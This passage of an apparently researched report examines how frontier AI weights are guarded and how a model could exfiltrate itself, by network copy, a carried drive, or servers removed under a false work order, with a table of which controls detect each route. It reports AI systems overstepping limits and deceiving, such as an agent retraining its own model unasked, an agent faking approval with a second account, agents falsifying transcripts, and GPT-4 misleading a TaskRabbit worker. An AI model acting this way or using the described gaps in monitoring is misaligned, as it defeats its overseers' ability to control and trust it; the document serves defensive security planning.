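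Dual authorization is somewhere in between. Two human custodians can refuse a model's request to write data to a drive, but they are a much weaker check if both rely on the same AI-written explanation of why the transfer is necessary. An operator worried about its own model should give the custodians a way to confirm the request with the person who supposedly needs the data.

Planning for this threat cannot be left to a later version of the standard. Thiergart and colleagues say that a building's construction requirements depend on whether the operator is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and autonomous AI. A company that builds only to prevent theft may have to rebuild later.

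### The cost to training

A very large training run can be spread over several data centers that regularly send each other weight updates. A full two-terabyte update would take half a year to send over a 1-megabit-per-second link, while a courier could carry one on a drive perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make this kind of training infeasible, and mention daily exchanges of drives as one speculative way to keep part of it going.

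Daily couriers would also make custody harder. Two sites that exchanged one drive each way every day would make 180 authorized shipments in a 90-day run, and each would need two custodians, a record, and erasure or return of the drive at the other end. Guards would get used to seeing drives with model weights leave the building, so an unauthorized drive would be harder to spot than at a site that never ships them.

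The alternative is to connect enclaves with fast encrypted links. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that anyone can secure such links over long distances against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and have asked outside experts to analyze the question. If the links can be secured, developers will have a strong case for dropping the rule on physical media. The links would then need their own protection, because a model could use them to copy itself between enclaves in minutes.

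### How far today's companies are from SL5

No AI developer is known to meet SL5. The task force's target is 2028 or 2029, and some of the parts do not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips lack features they want, and that private companies may need government help to vet their staff thoroughly enough. OpenAI's models reached the internet without permission several times in the summer of 2026, which suggests that they were not running on an isolated network.

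Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the United States would have the option of protecting AI systems from the most capable nation-states. The government has begun related work. In the summer of 2026, NIST published a first draft of SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centers. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and security gaps with basic recommendations.

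Some developers are also willing to delay their work to improve security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its weights. Six weeks is enough time to tighten network limits and access rules, but not to build a shielded building or design a new chip.

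### Who can reach the machines that run Claude

A developer that sells its model through cloud companies has to put copies of the weights in those companies' data centers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued there in late 2025 that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own security policy. The policy promised strong protection against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams, but not against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with access to systems that process the weights.

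Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, Anthropic's model, in ordinary data centers. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies backed an attempt to extract Claude's weights, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and alter the records of who had entered. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there or access logs that the host could not change. He believed a competent team with that much access could succeed without too much difficulty.

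Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections, without exception, in every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud. He could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least with current AI, and did not think that thousands of people at partner companies were authorized to access the weights.

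Another participant defended the cloud companies' technology, arguing that physical access to a server is different from being able to read its data. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of getting past such protections.

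Thiergart and colleagues give some support to Habryka on the technical point. They note that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design their security features to withstand physical attacks, and that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor. But this does not show that anyone could get past all of Amazon's other controls, and NCC Group's review is evidence that an ordinary employee could not. Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. His critics thought the chance was close to zero, because the executives could go to prison.

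The disagreement over the word "insider" may matter more in practice. Habryka read Anthropic's definition as one that could include 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that reading. A developer could avoid the argument by listing the jobs, at its own company and at each host, that involve touching the machines or drives that hold weights. It would need the same list to assign custody of that hardware.

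### The White House deadlines

Outside auditors may soon review some of these controls. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement named after the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work.

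The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the promises remain voluntary.

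The controls concern how models behave. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This would cover a model that broke into a storage system to copy its own weights. Mascellino's account of the accord does not mention custody of the weights, so an auditor could approve a company's controls without asking how many drives hold them or who last took one out of the building. The companies have until the end of January to add those questions to their minimum standards.

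## What physical tracking would record if an AI caused the move

Suppose a frontier model with two terabytes of weights runs in a data center that tracks its equipment as carefully as Google does. Staff scan every drive and server that moves and count all of them every 90 days, and guards check what leaves the building. If the model arranged for its weights to leave the data center, the route would determine which records changed, who noticed and how soon.

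### A copy sent over the network

If an AI sent the weights out over a network, the asset inventory, door logs, camera footage and erasure certificates would all stay correct, because nobody would have touched the hardware.

Signs of the move would be in software records. The storage system may log that a program read the weight files, the key-management system may log a request to decrypt them, and network equipment may record a large transfer. The operator has to monitor every way out. IAPS lists management networks, which administrators use to control servers remotely, as a possible exit alongside the main network, so monitoring only the main network could miss the transfer.

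A security team with an automatic alarm might see the transfer within minutes, but without one, months can pass before anyone looks at the right logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed a fourth case in which Claude gained access to a real organization's systems during a security test. The incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff only came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

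People outside the company might never hear about a theft. According to IAPS, most AI companies do not have to report security incidents, and OpenAI did not notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

### What Anthropic expects to catch

Anthropic has assessed several times in 2026 whether it would notice one of its own models stealing weights. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6 would very likely have to plan a theft openly in its written reasoning, and would visibly fail much more often than it succeeded. Anthropic expected its monitoring to detect a failed attempt, which would give the company time to add protection, and rated this monitoring a moderate safeguard.

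In April Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and lowered the rating to weak. It still expected to detect a failed attempt, but no longer predicted that failures would far outnumber successes, saying only that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". It also rated the security around the weights as a weak safeguard, although it thought any single attempt was somewhat unlikely to succeed.

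The argument became more formal in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains that for harms Anthropic could reverse, a model would have to try several times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, and Anthropic would notice at least one and respond. This reasoning is much weaker for self-exfiltration, because one unnoticed success is enough. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) therefore treats irreversible threats separately, and claims that Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from those too.

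In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future self-exfiltration. He also saw no reason to assume that its most capable internal model would do little damage if it escaped. Anthropic had argued in April that an escaped Claude would have relatively little potential to cause major harm. That may have been true of the model it assessed, but the argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic could not recall an escaped copy if the argument proved wrong.

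The chance of noticing an attempt also depends on where it happens. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of high-impact actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If a theft took ten suspicious actions and the monitor sampled at random, it would check at least one of them about 94% of the time at the higher rate and about 2% of the time at the lower one. The monitor would also have to flag that action as suspicious, and the weights might already be gone by then because it reviews actions after they happen.

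The August report lists ten controls that protect weights, including egress limits, two-person approval and hardware security keys. All ten concern accounts, software and networks, and none involves counting drives or searching people as they leave a building. The omission is understandable for a company that rents much of its computing power, but it leaves those jobs to the company's cloud providers.

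### Power and chip use

Copying a file uses very little electricity, so the data center's power meters would show nothing unusual. Running the copy would use much more. Two servers with eight H100 chips each could hold a one-terabyte version of the model and would draw roughly 20 kilowatts at full load, about as much as 16 American homes draw on average.

A power draw of 20 kilowatts would stand out in an apartment, but it is 0.02% of the load in a 100-megawatt data center. Even if the operator measured each rack separately, the power draw would show that the chips were busy but not which model they were running. If someone had rented the servers, the operator would expect the chips to be busy.

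Unexplained use is easier to notice when the chips' owner wants them for something else. Anthropic discusses this for a "rogue internal deployment", in which a model starts an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's own systems. Anthropic says suitable chips are so valuable that many of its staff could notice and investigate unwanted use, but in both February and April it rated this a weak safeguard. The rating is a judgment rather than a measured detection rate. It applies to chips inside the company, since a copy running in another company's data center would not leave Anthropic short of chips.

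### A copy that someone carries out

If the weights left on a drive, the inventory would show a change only if the drive was already listed. Pulling a listed drive out of a running server might set off an alarm immediately, and the next count, within 90 days, would show that the drive was missing. If someone had brought the drive from home, the best evidence would be a log of the system writing the files, together with door records and camera footage showing who was there.

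Someone would have to carry the drive, but that person might not know what was on it or who wanted it moved. AI models have already persuaded people to do small jobs for them. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed that, in a test by researchers, GPT-4 got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, after claiming to have a vision impairment. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people restocked the shelves.

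Neither example involved a secure building, where staff should be more suspicious of a stranger's request. Instructions sent through the normal work system are a more realistic concern. Intel reports that AI agents in its facilities generate work orders autonomously, which has reduced technicians' workload by 15–20% in early deployments. Intel's examples include the ultrapure water supply for making chips, not the storage of model weights. But technicians who get useful work orders from software every day have little reason to question another one.

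The technician could still ask why a drive has to leave, but a person should answer, because a model could give a harmless explanation for a suspicious work order it had written. Anthropic considers that a model might do this when engineers ask about suspicious code it had written.

### The recorder behind OpenAI's television

An inventory reveals little about objects that people bring in, as a criminal case in San Francisco illustrates. Federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on October 9, 2026, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty and will go on trial on January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

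On September 30, OpenAI staff found the device behind a television in the room, wrapped in toilet paper and connected to the television's USB port. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). An inventory count during those two days would have found the television in the right room with the right serial number, but the recorder had no inventory entry to check.

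Other records were more useful. Camera footage allegedly showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that OpenAI's security staff allegedly found a second, similar recorder in his unattended bag on October 5. Someone had also allegedly used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask about building a continuous recorder and encrypting a memory card.

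OpenAI says it has no evidence that Alfozan stole its source code or its customers' data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24, after his lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. Nothing in the allegations suggests that an AI system directed anyone, and a conference room is easier to enter than a data center. But the inventory would miss a small storage device whether it held audio or model weights.

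An operator can look for such devices by inspecting rooms and ports for anything without a tag. Automatic discovery software would help only if the device joined the company's network, which a drive does not have to do.

### Servers that leave under a routine order

Moving servers changes more records than either kind of copying, but a false order can make them all look normal. Suppose an order lists 100 working servers as obsolete. Technicians disconnect them, staff scan them out, the guard checks the paperwork and a truck takes them away. Their slots are now empty and the inventory lists the servers as retired, so the next count will match the records.

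People who did not rely on the order might still notice the move. Anyone using the servers would see them stop responding, probably within minutes, and could ask why. Location verification could show within about a day that the chips had stopped replying or were replying from too far away. The recycling company might report that an expected delivery had not arrived. Finance staff might ask about the resale money at the end of the quarter, but by then someone could have copied any drives inside the servers.

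If the AI only had the servers reassigned, they would keep responding from the same racks. To detect this, the operator would have to compare the work running on them with the jobs people had approved. This is where staff who are short of chips are most likely to help, because they want to know who is using the missing ones.

### How much AI already runs in data centers

Any false order would have to get into the operator's systems, which increasingly include AI. By the end of 2025, makers of data center management software were adding AI functions they had tested with business customers, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators. One such function recommends where to place hardware. This kind of software often contains the asset inventory too, so the AI may be working in the same software as the records needed to investigate it.

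Some tools only give advice, such as an agent built on an Nvidia model that diagnoses alarms and recommends actions to human technicians (Data Centre Magazine, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *From reactive operations to autonomous infrastructure* (2026) reports that operations teams can now use agents to sort alerts and carry out certain repairs without constant oversight. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell sell software designed to fix faults with no engineer involved, according to a later issue of Data Centre Magazine.

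These accounts come largely from trade publications and suppliers, and they are more informative about what the products can do than about how many data centers rely on them. Restarting a failed service requires far less authority than sending a server out of the building. An operator can permit an agent to restart services without permitting it to send servers out, but has to check that the software enforces that restriction.

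### Why a record the AI can edit is not evidence about the AI

A clean record is reassuring only if a theft would probably have left a mark on it. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that its AI has arranged to have servers moved. Its records would show a discrepancy 95% of the time if that had happened, and 1% of the time through ordinary mistakes if it had not. The records turn out to be clean. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI moved the servers is now:

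0.01 × 0.05 ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05%, or about one in 2,000

Suppose the AI can correct any entry that would expose it, so the records would look clean 99% of the time in either case. Clean records would then leave the operator's estimate at 1%, where it started. The inventory would no longer be evidence about the AI, though it may still help the operator find lost equipment.

Missing records cause the same problem without any tampering. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which agents ran without monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff discovered the agents when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

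In another case, a setting that switched off some of Anthropic's filters against biological misuse also switched off the log of what they would have flagged. Both were off for about eleven months, across around 133 million exchanges. An operator should keep a control and its log under separate settings, so that a single mistake or action by an AI cannot disable both.

### Keeping the records independent

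An append-only log lets people and software add entries but not change or delete old ones. One way to build it is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The operator has to keep copies of recent fingerprints on a system that the AI cannot reach, or the AI could alter an entry and recalculate all the fingerprints that follow. The log also preserves any false entries it receives. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts as they worked, and storing those transcripts in an append-only log would not have corrected them.

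People therefore need to check the equipment itself, by finding every listed server and by looking up every server on the floor in the list. If an AI deleted a server's entry and had the server removed, neither check would find a discrepancy, because the server would be missing from both the list and the room. To detect the removal, the operator would have to compare its records with a third source, such as the manufacturer's invoices. Staff also need to test some of the machines instead of trusting their labels, as the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case illustrate.

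Approval to remove equipment should be separate from permission to maintain it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the security company Irregular (which also supplied Anthropic's test environment), describes an experiment that illustrates the danger of combining permissions. The same open-weight model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. Researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. Without being told to train or replace anything, the agent retrained the shared model and put the new version into service, which also changed the model that future copies of the agent would use.

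The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the system for deploying models. Irregular found that agents were less likely to choose retraining when they had a clear way to fix the application instead, and that they did not reliably complete the whole process. But two legitimate engineering steps together made a change that nobody had separately authorized. An agent that could both declare servers obsolete and order their collection would pose a similar problem, even if it were only trying to free up space and had no aim of escaping.

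The approvals must also come from real people. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used a second account it controlled to fake an approval, according to ai.rud.is. Requiring two accounts to approve a removal would not stop an agent that controlled both. Approvals are much harder to fake when two custodians must identify themselves in person, each with their own hardware key.

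Finally, the guard or custodian should confirm the removal outside the ordering system. They can look up the named requester in a staff directory, instead of using the contact details on the order, and ask whether they made the request. AI can imitate voices, so asking in person is safer than calling. Checking every item this way would be impractical at a company like Google, which sends out thousands of drives a day. An operator could reserve these checks for complete AI servers and any drive that has held weights, and approve other equipment in batches.

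### Which controls detect which route

The table assumes that the controls work as intended and that the AI cannot edit their results.

| Control | Network copy | Carried copy | Moved hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory count every 90 days | Blind: no object moves | May detect: finds a missing registered drive, but not a copy on a drive from outside | May detect: finds unexplained gaps, but not servers that a false order lists as retired |
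| Comparison with purchase records and proof of disposal | Blind: the operator still has everything it bought | May detect: only if a registered drive left | Detects: every server must be present or have confirmed disposal, unless only the holder changed |
| Search at the exit | Blind: nobody carries anything out | May detect: a small drive is easy to miss | May detect: servers are easy to see, but a false order can make them look authorized |
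| Confirmation with the person who supposedly asked | Blind: the transfer needs no removal order | May detect: only if the drive left under an order | Detects: the person says they never asked, if the removal went through an order |
| Logs of file access and drive writing | May detect: shows a program reading the weights, which may look routine | May detect: shows someone or something writing the copy, whichever drive they use | Blind: moving a server does not require opening its files |
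| Egress limits and traffic monitoring | May detect: a large transfer stands out, but a slow or compressed one may not | Blind: the data does not cross the network exit | May detect: the servers stop sending traffic, but a false order can explain why |
| Location verification | Blind: the original chips have not moved | Blind: it locates chips, not drives | Detects: replies stop or arrive too late, except after a short move or a reassignment |
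| Power and chip use | May detect: only if someone at the destination investigates unexplained use | May detect: for the same reason, once someone runs the copy | May detect: staff notice missing capacity or chips busy with unapproved work |
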